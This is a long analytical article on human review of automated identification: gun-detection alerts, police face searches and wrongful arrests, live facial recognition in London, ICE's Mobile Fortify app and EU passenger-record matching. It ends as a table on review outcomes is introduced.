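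Omnilert defends a sensitive system by saying that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". Its technology missed a gun on 22 January 2025, when a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing a 16-year-old girl and then himself. An injured student has since sued Omnilert. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports his allegation that the company later removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added warnings about false alerts.

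Whether a more sensitive setting would have helped at Antioch depends on why the system failed. Omnilert says the gun was not visible to the camera, in which case no setting would have detected it. A spokesperson for the Nashville schools said the gunman was not close enough for an accurate reading. If so, a more sensitive setting might have produced an alert, though perhaps not early enough to save anyone.

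Even if Omnilert is right about which error is worse, that only justifies showing reviewers more of the doubtful images, not sending armed police after the reviewers have rejected one. The extra images would also make the reviewers' work harder, and some might start cancelling alerts without looking. The county could check for this by mixing staged images of guns into the alerts and recording how many the reviewers cancel.

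## Police face searches that name a suspect

In retrospective facial recognition, police take an image of an unknown suspect and search a database of known faces for people who look similar. Live facial recognition instead uses cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. After a retrospective search, police have to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and people make many mistakes at this task in experiments. Several innocent people have spent hours or months in custody after a retrospective search, even though an officer or a witness had looked at the match and accepted it.

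### From a crime-scene image to an arrest

In Britain the image usually comes from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a doorbell camera or social media. A trained operator enters it into the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in police custody. The software scores how closely each photograph resembles the image and lists the closest ones. The operator compares those faces with the image by eye and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer, who checks it again. The officer should then make enquiries, for example about where the person was that day, before deciding whether to make an arrest. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests of the system states that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and that investigators must always look for corroboration before acting on it.

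American police search mugshots and driver's licence photographs in much the same way. In Detroit, examiners with FBI training compare the proportions, angles and shapes of facial features, according to the police department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025).

Visual checks can catch an obvious mismatch, such as a wrong age or a missing scar. But unlike the enquiries, they add no new information. They compare the appearance of the same two faces as the software does, so they are weakest when the software has found a stranger who closely resembles the suspect.

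### Why the list always contains lookalikes

A search has two main settings, the number of candidates to return and the match threshold. If the police set no threshold, the software always returns the most similar faces in the database, even when the suspect is not there. In that case, every candidate is the wrong person, but the closest match may still look very convincing.

In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Police National Database's facial recognition software. The results depended heavily on whether the person being searched for was in the database. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs. The software ranked the volunteer's photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where the database contained one. At a threshold of 0.7, 32.6% of searches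 for volunteers who were not in the database returned at least one wrong person.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches at that threshold, and half the suspects are in the database. About 499 searches would return a list that includes the right person, and 163 would return a list of only other people, which is about a quarter of all the lists returned. If only one suspect in ten were in the database, that share would rise to three quarters. The detective usually doesn't know which kind of list a search has returned.

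The real database is about 100 times larger than the test database, so it is more likely to include the suspect, but it also contains far more strangers whom the software could pick. The test photographs were also mostly clear, while many CCTV stills are unclear.

### Why a line-up adds little

Police sometimes put the top candidate's photograph in a line-up and ask a witness to pick out the culprit. In an ordinary line-up, the suspect is there for a reason other than appearance, such as possession of the stolen goods, so the witness's choice adds separate information. After a face search, the suspect is there because they look like the culprit. The ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, argues that false matches often look so much like the real suspect that they taint any later identification.

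Suppose a witness viewing a line-up would pick the real culprit 70% of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, and an innocent lookalike found by a face search 50% of the time. A detective who thinks the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty should raise that to about 88% if the witness picks the suspect, but only to about 58% if police found the suspect through a face search. The witness may feel equally sure in both cases.

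### Three arrests in Detroit

Line-ups of this kind led to all three of Detroit's known wrongful arrests from face searches, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. All three people arrested were Black. In 2019 the software matched shop video of a theft to Robert Williams's driver's licence photograph. A security contractor then picked him out of a line-up. The contractor had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person, so the line-up only repeated the software's comparison. At the time, Detroit had no policy on face searches and had not trained its officers in the dangers of such searches, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

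A search in the same year led police to Michael Oliver, and they again relied on a line-up. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking and kept her in a cell for 11 hours. Detroit had added more human review by then. Police said in a statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that the department wrote a specific policy after Williams's arrest, which included three independent sign-offs. The extra reviewers evidently did not protect Woodruff, and they may well have made the same mistake if they all examined the same pair of faces.

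In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to follow new rules. Police may not arrest anyone solely on the result of a face search, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They may not hold such a line-up without independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. This last rule probably matters most, because without it a detective could treat a witness's choice as corroboration of the search.

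Police and prosecutors must also tell defence lawyers about a search. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, says in ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* that people charged after a scan and a line-up often face strong pressure to plead guilty. A guilty plea could mean the error is never discovered. The settlement therefore also requires Detroit police to review cases from 2017 to 2023 and notify a prosecutor if they find an arrest made without independent evidence. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

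Detroit police ran 136 face searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. All nine in 2025 were for Black males, and only one produced a lead. The settlement doesn't cap the number of searches, and the police chief had already tightened the rules in August 2023, after Woodruff's arrest. Detectives may have become more cautious or lost interest in leads they had to corroborate. So few searches can lead to few wrongful arrests and help solve few crimes. The figures don't show how many cases went unsolved as a result.

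### Angela Lipps and the fake ID

In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on one of the cards through Clearview AI, a commercial face-search program. It returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away.

West Fargo's detectives decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. They shared the lead with Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched the surveillance pictures of the woman in the banks. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, points out that the person using a fake ID is not necessarily the person in its photograph. Even an accurate match could therefore have led to the wrong woman.

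A detective in Fargo also checked the match by comparing it with Lipps's social media and driver's licence photographs, according to charging documents cited in Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*. Police then obtained a warrant, and US marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, and nobody interviewed her in any depth until 19 December. Her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee during the frauds, and the charges were dropped on 24 December. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* adds that part of her time in the Tennessee jail also involved unrelated probation violations, so the match may not account for all 108 days.

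Lipps is suing the city and the detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that the woman in the bank footage had different facial features, tattoos and build, and that no bank witness identified Lipps. The defendants deny that the detective presented the match as a positive identification or relied on it alone. They acknowledge that Fargo police had no written policy on face searches and no in-house training, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city has since asked a federal judge to dismiss the case.

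After the case, Zibolski banned Fargo police from using face searches run by other local police departments and ordered training for investigators. The ban would have prevented this arrest, but it doesn't address the main fault, which was that Fargo's detectives didn't find out whether Lipps had ever been in North Dakota. West Fargo's detectives had treated the match with proper caution, and a search of a state database could also have returned a lookalike.

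### Alvi Choudhury

Police in England made a similar mistake when they arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police's software had matched him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. He says in New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) that he has never visited the city. He spent nine hours in custody, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The group also mentions a roofer in London who ended up in court because of a false match.

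Under the national procedure, a trained operator and an investigating officer should both have compared Choudhury's face with the footage. Either both did so and accepted the wrong man, or the procedure wasn't followed. In either case, the distance between his home and the burglary was a good reason to make more enquiries before acting on the match.

### Unequal false matches

The National Physical Laboratory also compared error rates between groups. In the table, "right person found" covers searches for people in the database. The other columns show how often a search for someone not in the database returned at least one wrong candidate.

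| Match threshold | Right person found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

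At a match threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database was about 100 times as likely to return a false match as the same kind of search for a white woman. The false match rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so race alone does not explain the pattern. Searches for people under 42 also produced more false matches than searches for older people.

The people harmed are those in the database whom the software wrongly lists, and most of them belong to the same group as the person in the image. The laboratory estimated who they would be if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, white men would be 29% of the wrong top candidates, compared with 69% of arrests, while Asian men would be 27%, compared with 7% of arrests.

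Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold for a potential match. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs soon reversed the change because forces complained of fewer leads.

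Forces saw the fall in leads as a loss, but many of the missing leads may have been false. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lost only about 8% of the correct matches. Real crime-scene images are often worse than the test photographs, so correct matches would score lower and the police would have lost more of them. Forces could find out how many by recording how many leads at each score turned out to be right.

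The Home Office and the police chiefs' council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office says the operational setting finds a true match in over 99% of searches, which in the laboratory's results corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. If the threshold is in that range, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database would return a false match. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

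Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government has chosen replacement software from the company Idemia and plans to make it available to police in 2027. In independent tests, the new software had settings with no significant difference between groups. Using those settings would remove an injustice, but even an unbiased search returns lookalikes.

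### The police case for face searches

The main argument for face searches is speed. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about 14 days without face searches and typically minutes with them. The same force ran a search on CCTV images and arrested Craig Walters within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus. He later received a life sentence. A quick arrest in a case like this may prevent another attack, and a private search also spares suspects the publicity of a media appeal.

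Between April 2024 and March 2025, London's Metropolitan Police received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified the suspect in 10,431 of them, using facial recognition for 2,126. Mike Neville, a former detective who founded the force's unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces, says people still made 80% of the identifications. He asks why the money goes to technology and not to staff.

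But 2,126 identifications in a year is a lot for one city. The figures would be more useful if they showed how many of those suspects an officer would have recognised anyway, how much staff time each method took and how many of the identifications were correct.

### The 2026 inspection

In November 2026 HMICFRS, the policing inspectorate for England and Wales, published its findings on retrospective face searches. It called the software valuable and proportionate when police use it properly, but found that forces needed to do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrest. Its summary, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, says that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors' finding that, in a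 small number of cases, overreliance on the software "led to inappropriate investigative action".

A Home Office survey published at the same time suggests that the confusion is common. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of the officers who replied thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible database users replied, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

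Auditing and record-keeping were also poor. Forces must audit 1% of their searches. Of the 43 forces, 2 had audited the correct number, 10 had audited more, 7 had not appointed an auditor, 2 had auditors without access to the database, and 22 sent incomplete returns or none. According to Big Brother Watch's summary, forces were also failing to record how they used the tool, so someone could become a suspect without any documented reason.

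Forces make more than 300,000 search requests a year but generally could not show that the searches improved their performance, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The inspectors also could not establish whether the software's bias had contributed to wrongful arrests. Police chiefs' documents from November 2025 stated that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but the limited records make this weak reassurance.

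The inspectorate made 16 recommendations. By the end of June 2027, every force should have a policy on these searches, and the College of Policing should make sure national investigator training covers them. The Home Office should consider new legislation and a statutory code of practice. By the end of 2027, police chiefs should define the data that forces must collect on results, and the government should set up independent oversight of all police facial recognition. A new national system should also be running by then, with mandatory training.

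These changes would make good decisions more likely and bad ones easier to find. But officers are already required to corroborate every match, and some did not know this or did not do it. A rule specifying which evidence counts as corroboration would be easier for supervisors to enforce.

### Would the arrest stand without the match?

Under one rule, an officer must set the match aside and consider whether the remaining evidence would still support an arrest. The officer must also set aside anything that only repeats the match, such as a line-up or a colleague's opinion that the faces look alike. The remaining evidence is independent of the match if it would point to the suspect even if the two faces looked nothing alike. Phone records that place the suspect at the scene would count, even if the police requested them only because of the match.

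Williams's arrest would fail this test if the line-up was the only other evidence. Lipps's would too if her complaint is accurate, though Fargo says its investigators also used other methods. The test would also make clear to reviewers that looking at the photographs again can't make up for a lack of other evidence.

Existing rules differ in how much independent evidence they require. Maryland's 2024 law requires "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification". The ACLU of Maryland wants the state's model policy to make clear that a line-up cannot meet this requirement. Detroit's settlement requires independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime, but that evidence apparently need not be enough to justify an arrest by itself.

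The strict version of the test can delay the arrest of a dangerous suspect, who might then escape or attack again. Suppose a face search names a man who lives on the victim's street and owns a car like the one in the footage. Neither fact would justify an arrest alone, but together with the match they make a fairly strong case. Under the strict version, the police would still have to wait for more evidence. The weaker version would allow the arrest, but it needs a reviewer who can distinguish meaningful evidence from trivial evidence, such as the suspect living in the same city as the victim.

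A sensible compromise would be to apply the strict test unless waiting would put someone in danger. In a case like Lipps's, the test would have hindered the police very little, because the bank frauds were about two months old when the marshals arrested her and the records that cleared her already existed.

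## Face scans on the street in Britain and the United States

Detectives can take weeks to check a match from a face search before they arrest anyone, but an officer on the street has to decide within moments. British police use live facial recognition, which directs them to passers-by they may have had no other reason to notice. American immigration agents pick someone out first, then scan the person's face with a phone to find out who they are.

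### From watchlist to stop in London

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live facial recognition more than any other British force. The High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes the Met's current policy, which dates from September 2024. The Met may use the cameras at crime hotspots, to protect major events and infrastructure, or where it has specific intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be present. Each deployment has its own watchlist, which can include suspects, people wanted by the courts and offenders under court-ordered restrictions. Police delete the list within 24 hours.

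The system issues an alert when a passing face scores above the match threshold, which has been 0.64 since July 2024. It immediately deletes everyone else's facial data and blurs their faces on the operator's screen.

Trained officers then compare the two images and decide whether to approach the person. Under the policy, an alert must not automatically lead to a stop and does not by itself justify an arrest, search or detention. But the policy also sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person, so an officer who has doubts must go against that expectation to leave the person alone.

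The court's figures are rare evidence of how well this check works. Between 1 January and 10 October 2025 the system issued 12 false alerts, and in four of those cases officers did not engage with the person. If they held back because they spotted the mistake, they caught a third of the false alerts by looking at the images, but they may have lost some of the four people in the crowd. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, says in Eastern Eye's *London police win court battle over live facial recognition* that none of the year's 12 false alerts led to an arrest. Officers therefore seem to have caught the remaining mistakes by talking to people, though 12 cases are very few. The figures also leave out any correct alerts that officers wrongly dismissed.

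The Home Office says in *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that the technology is "not automated decision making", because an officer always decides what to do. This is a fair description of arrests but is less convincing for the initial approach to a person, which officers made after eight of the 12 false alerts.

### What the Met has and has not published

The Met used live facial recognition 23 times in 2023, 180 times in 2024 and 231 times in 2025, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026). Zoë Garbett is a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology. In 2025 the cameras scanned about 4.2 million faces. Police arrested 1,130 people as a result and stopped another 925 without taking further action.

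The software had probably identified nearly all of the 925 correctly, since only about a dozen false alerts are known, though Garbett presents them as Londoners whose day the police disrupted. Some were probably registered sex offenders whose compliance with court conditions the police wanted to check. Others may have been on the watchlist because of out-of-date information, which comparing faces cannot reveal. The Met could clarify this by publishing the reason for each stop and its outcome. The mayor told Garbett that police do not currently have to make a record when they stop and speak to someone.

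The Met tested cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. Staff monitored them remotely while officers waited on the streets. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 faces, compared with one for every 3,700 across the Met's deployments in 2025. Statewatch's *England* cites a Met press release that reports "just one false alert".

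The Met has not released its full evaluation of the pilot. It told Statewatch that the information would appear in its annual report around October 2026, but Biometric Update found in November that the report was still not out. The Home Office points to a significant fall in crime around Croydon during the deployment. An evaluation could show whether crime also fell in similar areas without cameras. Meanwhile, the Met has planned fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

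The most recent large deployment was at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival. The system issued 214 alerts, which contributed to 121 of the 636 arrests there, according to Arab48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026). Police also used it to identify 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The article gives no number of false alerts.

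The Met has also declined to tell Garbett how many officers it uses at deployments, and the mayor says nobody collates the specific costs. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge whether the same officers would have found more wanted people by knocking on doors. It is also unclear how well trained the reviewers are. In a November 2026 audit, the data protection regulator found that the Met does not refresh its live facial recognition training or officially record who has completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The regulator still rated the Met "reasonable" overall.

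### Errors per scan and errors per alert

Police in Western Australia trialled live facial recognition from June to October 2026. The software scanned 1,380,882 faces and issued 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is the share of scans that produced a false alert. The nine errors made up 3.1% of alerts.

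Both percentages are correct. The first helps an innocent person decide whether to worry about walking past the camera, while the second helps an officer decide how far to trust an alert and is also useful to the person stopped. The force prints the first directly after the number of alerts, where a reader could easily mistake it for the second.

| Deployment | False alerts as a share of scans | False alerts as a share of alerts |
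|---|---|---|
| South Wales, 2017–18 | Unknown | 72% (208 of 290) |
| Met, January to 10 September 2024 | 0.003% | 2.1% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 0.00065% | 3.1% (9 of 292) |
| British Transport Police, London stations, 2026 | About 0.0002% | 100% (1 of 1) |

The last row comes from Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Between February and July, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at railway stations. The trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time. It produced one alert, which was false. One alert is far too few to estimate how reliable future alerts would be. The trial has the lowest error rate per scan in the table, yet it led to no arrests. The rate per scan is a poor measure of a system's usefulness, because a camera that never issued an alert would have an error rate of zero.

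Neither rate includes the wanted people whom the cameras miss. The Home Office puts the chance of detecting someone on the watchlist at 89%, so about one in nine such people would walk past undetected.

Longer watchlists also produce more false alerts. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests at a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly flagged one person in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the list, and one in 6,000 with 10,000. Garbett reports that the Met's lists have grown at nearly every deployment, but the higher threshold has reduced false alerts. In the first part of 2024 the Met had one false alert for every 33,435 faces. Rowley's figures for 2025 are 12 false alerts among more than three million faces, or at most one in 250,000. His totals probably leave out the end of the year, since the full-year count was 4.2 million faces.

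Fewer errors are better for the public, but they may make things harder for the people the software still misidentifies. In South Wales, officers learned from experience that most alerts were wrong. At Western Australia's rate, an officer would see about 31 correct alerts for each false one, and might well be slow to believe someone who said the computer had made a mistake.

### *Bridges* and the officer as a safeguard

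The early South Wales figures come from a legal case about whether police can rely on an officer's check. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed the force's cameras had captured his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's policies left too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider in advance whether a policy might discriminate.

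A lower court had given weight to a "human failsafe", the judges' term for the requirement that two people, including at least one officer, decide to act on a match before police approached anyone. This resembles the two-person check in the EU's AI Act. The Court of Appeal held that it was not enough to satisfy the equality duty, which governs how a public body makes its policy, whatever the outcome of an individual stop. People also make mistakes, especially in identifying strangers, and judges have to warn juries about this in criminal trials. The check also did not address Bridges's complaint that the force had never found out whether its software might be biased.

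That last reason applies well beyond this case, because a reviewer who sees one match at a time cannot detect bias. A South Wales Police officer had looked for a pattern across the 290 alerts. He found that 98% of the correct ones and 98.5% of the false ones involved people he classed as "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no bias. The court rejected this because he did not know who had walked past without triggering an alert. About three false alerts involved people of other ethnicities, which would be few if those people made up 10% of the crowd but a lot if they made up 0.5%.

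The force could not supply the missing denominator because it deleted the data of everyone who didn't match. This rule protects privacy but made bias harder to detect, so police have to test for bias separately. The National Physical Laboratory has since tested the software that the Met and South Wales Police use, and found no statistically significant differences by race or sex at the settings those forces use. But Essex Police paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

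*Bridges* does not mean that an officer's check is worthless. The court decided only that it could not replace an investigation into bias.

### Shaun Thompson's stop and his legal challenge

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with a group that patrols London's streets to keep young people out of violence, walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge station. The software matched him to his brother, who was wanted on a court warrant for breach of bail after allegedly seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted that Thompson was the wanted man, but they still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. The stop lasted 30 minutes, according to *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026).

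Thompson, who is Black, says in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment* that his bank cards and passport "weren't enough to convince the police". According to the judgment, a passport photograph on his phone confirmed his identity, and officers ended the stop after considering police records about his brother. Both accounts could be true if the officers first dismissed his identification and later accepted it.

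A closer look at the two faces would probably not have shown whether they belonged to the same man, because brothers often look alike. For the same reason, a somewhat higher threshold might not have prevented the alert. Once the officers had doubts, they should have quickly checked the police records, which did not depend on Thompson's appearance, instead of leaving him to prove that he was someone else.

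Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took legal action in May 2024. The Met reviewed its policy, published the current version that September and later paid him a settlement. The two then challenged the new policy, arguing that it still left officers too much discretion and so breached the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. It found that the rules on purpose, watchlists and locations, together with approval by senior officers, were clear enough to prevent arbitrary use.

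The Met won, but the ruling is narrow. The judges did not decide whether officers had treated Thompson lawfully, because that part of the case had already settled. They also did not decide whether scanning millions of people to arrest about a thousand is proportionate, because the claimants had not raised the point. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

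Thompson said on the day of the judgment that he would appeal, and in September Arab48 reported that Big Brother Watch was backing the attempt. In May 2026, without waiting for the outcome, the Met used live facial recognition to police a protest for the first time, at a march organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. The government announced in November that it would put police facial recognition under a specific law, with a regulator able to pause deployments.

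### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that two American agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), use to identify people. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app shows biographical details and whether the person is under an order of removal, Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, an article for the news site 404 Media. The app can also capture fingerprints and photographs of identity documents. CBP's systems compare what the app captures with hundreds of millions of records.

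A search this large can return far more false matches than a comparison with a London watchlist. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the Met's system, the software made about one false match for every 60 million comparisons between two faces. At that rate, each search of 200 million photographs would return about three wrong people. Mobile Fortify may well use a stricter threshold, which would reduce false matches, and a close-up photograph should reduce them too.

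The app's failure to find someone proves little about their immigration status. During an operation in Florida, an officer said that the app gives a "hit" if the person has been arrested before and their photograph is in a database. Many citizens have never been arrested, so by that account the app might not find them.

Agency officials say that agents have used the app more than 100,000 times, a figure that the Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* takes from the Wall Street Journal. It comes without a count of wrong matches, so outsiders cannot calculate the error rate per scan or per match. 404 Media reported that the app returned two different wrong names for the same woman. Both names could not be right, so the results alone gave agents a reason to distrust the app.

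### Can a match outweigh a birth certificate?

ICE officials have reportedly said that a match definitively establishes someone's status, and that agents may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* attributes this to a report by three campaign groups. The claim goes back to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, who said in 2025 that ICE officials had told him and his colleagues so. His account of what officials said is weaker evidence than a written rule. The campaigners say that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, has released no policy on the app despite requests from Congress.

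If the account is accurate, the agent's review is nearly useless in the cases where it matters most. A birth certificate is independent evidence that can expose a false match. Some certificates are forged or belong to someone else, so an agent need not accept every one, but should check a suspicious one with the office that issued it. Under the reported rule, a person in Shaun Thompson's position could produce genuine papers and still be detained because they resemble someone else.

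The app can also correct human mistakes. Jesus Gutiérrez, an American citizen, told immigration agents about his citizenship, but they did not believe him until a scan supported him. Without the app, they might have detained him for longer. His case fits the government's claim that Mobile Fortify has led to fewer detentions of people with legal status, although The Independent's article includes no figures for this. The case is also troubling because he needed a photograph in a government database to be believed.

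A DHS spokeswoman calls the app a lawful tool that supports "accurate identity and immigration-status verification". The department says formal privacy oversight strictly limits how agents use the data. Similar apps have helped in Britain, where some police forces let officers photograph a person they have already approached and cannot identify. In one case, the Home Office reports, officers identified a barely conscious man who had jumped from a bridge, then gave the ambulance service his medication details.

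Gutiérrez's case and the birth certificate rule are compatible with a policy under which a scan may be enough to release someone but never enough to detain them. A scan that supports what a person has already said gives agents two sources that agree, but if it contradicts the person's documents, somebody has to investigate. This policy would sometimes free a person whom the government could lawfully deport. That seems a smaller harm than locking up a citizen, and agents could still detain people on other evidence.

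Some objections would remain even if the scans were more accurate. According to the campaigners' report, a lawsuit in Maine alleges that DHS used Mobile Fortify and other surveillance tools to intimidate people who filmed ICE arrests. Those people may fear a correct match more than a false one. The report also says that the government keeps the data for 15 years, whereas the Met immediately deletes the facial data of people who don't match. In November 2025 four senators demanded that ICE stop using the app, citing risks to privacy and civil liberties.

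### The plan for local police

ICE plans to give a second face-scanning app to local police, potentially at more than a thousand agencies, according to an internal DHS document that Cox obtained and reported on in June 2026. The app would let officers check a person's immigration status against a database of hundreds of millions of images.

Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told Cox that the plan would draw police into immigration decisions they are not trained to make. Training would help, but the number of scans may matter more. If one scan in 1,000 gave a wrong name, 100,000 scans would misidentify about 100 people, and a million scans about 1,000. Each of those people would then need a local officer who was willing, and allowed, to trust their documents rather than the phone's result.

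## Europe's rule that passenger matches be checked by hand

In the EU, software compares airline bookings with police databases and with patterns that investigators associate with crime. EU law requires a person to review every match before it goes to the officers who might act on it. The officials who do this usually have a day or more, whereas an immigration agent checking a match on a phone has only moments.

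### From a booking to a match

A passenger name record (PNR) is the file an airline keeps on a booking. It can include the itinerary, contact details, means of payment, seat number, luggage and travel agent. Passengers supply most of this and airlines don't have to verify it, so some records contain spelling mistakes or little more than a name and a flight.

*Directive (EU) 2016/681* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2016), known as the PNR Directive, requires airlines to send passenger records for every flight between the EU and a country outside it. Each participating country has a specialised office, called the passenger information unit, that receives the records 24 to 48 hours before departure and again after boarding.

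The unit's software looks for passengers in databases of wanted people and objects, such as the Schengen Information System, through which European police and border guards share alerts. It also applies preset criteria, combinations of details that fit a known pattern of crime. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of how the Directive was working, gives examples including a last-minute ticket bought with cash on a drug-trafficking route, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay.

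A database match points to someone the authorities have already decided to look for, so the reviewer mainly has to check whether the passenger is that person. When a passenger matches preset criteria instead, the police may never have heard of them, and the reviewer has to judge whether an unusual booking is a reason for suspicion. Someone flying to a funeral, for example, might buy a late ticket and carry almost no luggage.

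### What a match can lead to

After the review, the unit may pass the passenger's details to the police, customs or another authority. Officers may then question, search or arrest the passenger or, where the law allows it, refuse entry. In one case the Commission describes, criteria based on earlier arrests picked out a passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin. In another, officers met a plane because one passenger was banned from the country over links to a terrorist organisation, and they sent that person back the same day.

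Matches can also protect travellers. PNR data showed that three children were flying out of Europe alone, and officials at the destination found that the person waiting for them was a convicted sex offender. National authorities chose these cases, so the cases don't show how often a match is useful.

A match must not jeopardise the right of EU citizens and others with free movement rights to enter a member state. The Directive's preamble adds that states must not use the results to deny asylum seekers a safe and effective legal route into the EU.

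### Two rules about human decisions

Article 6 of the Directive requires each match to be reviewed individually "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it on. Article 7 forbids the authorities that receive the match from taking any decision that significantly affects a person "only by reason of the automated processing of PNR data". According to the Commission, every member state has written the review requirement into national law.

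Passengers depend mostly on Article 6, because the word "only" makes Article 7 easy to satisfy. An officer who searches a passenger on the unit's advice is relying on a human review, however brief. If the reviewer simply clicked "confirm", the search would be what the researcher Ben Wagner calls quasi-automation.

Some false matches arise because a passenger has the same name as a wanted person. A date of birth usually distinguishes the two, since a 50-year period contains about 18,000 dates and people with the same name will rarely share one. It gives the reviewer new information, unlike a second look at two similar faces. But bookings often lack a date of birth, especially for flights within the EU. The Commission notes that many matches would never reach a reviewer if the software had more such details to compare.

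A reviewer's decision can also affect later trips. The Directive lets a unit store the result when a match proves wrong, so that the same innocent traveller isn't flagged again. If a reviewer wrongly clears a wanted person, the stored result might keep that person from being flagged again too.

### How many matches survive review

In 2019 the software matched 0.59% of passengers, and the units passed on the details of 0.11% of all passengers to other authorities. The table converts the Commission's percentages for 2018 and 2019 into numbers of people.

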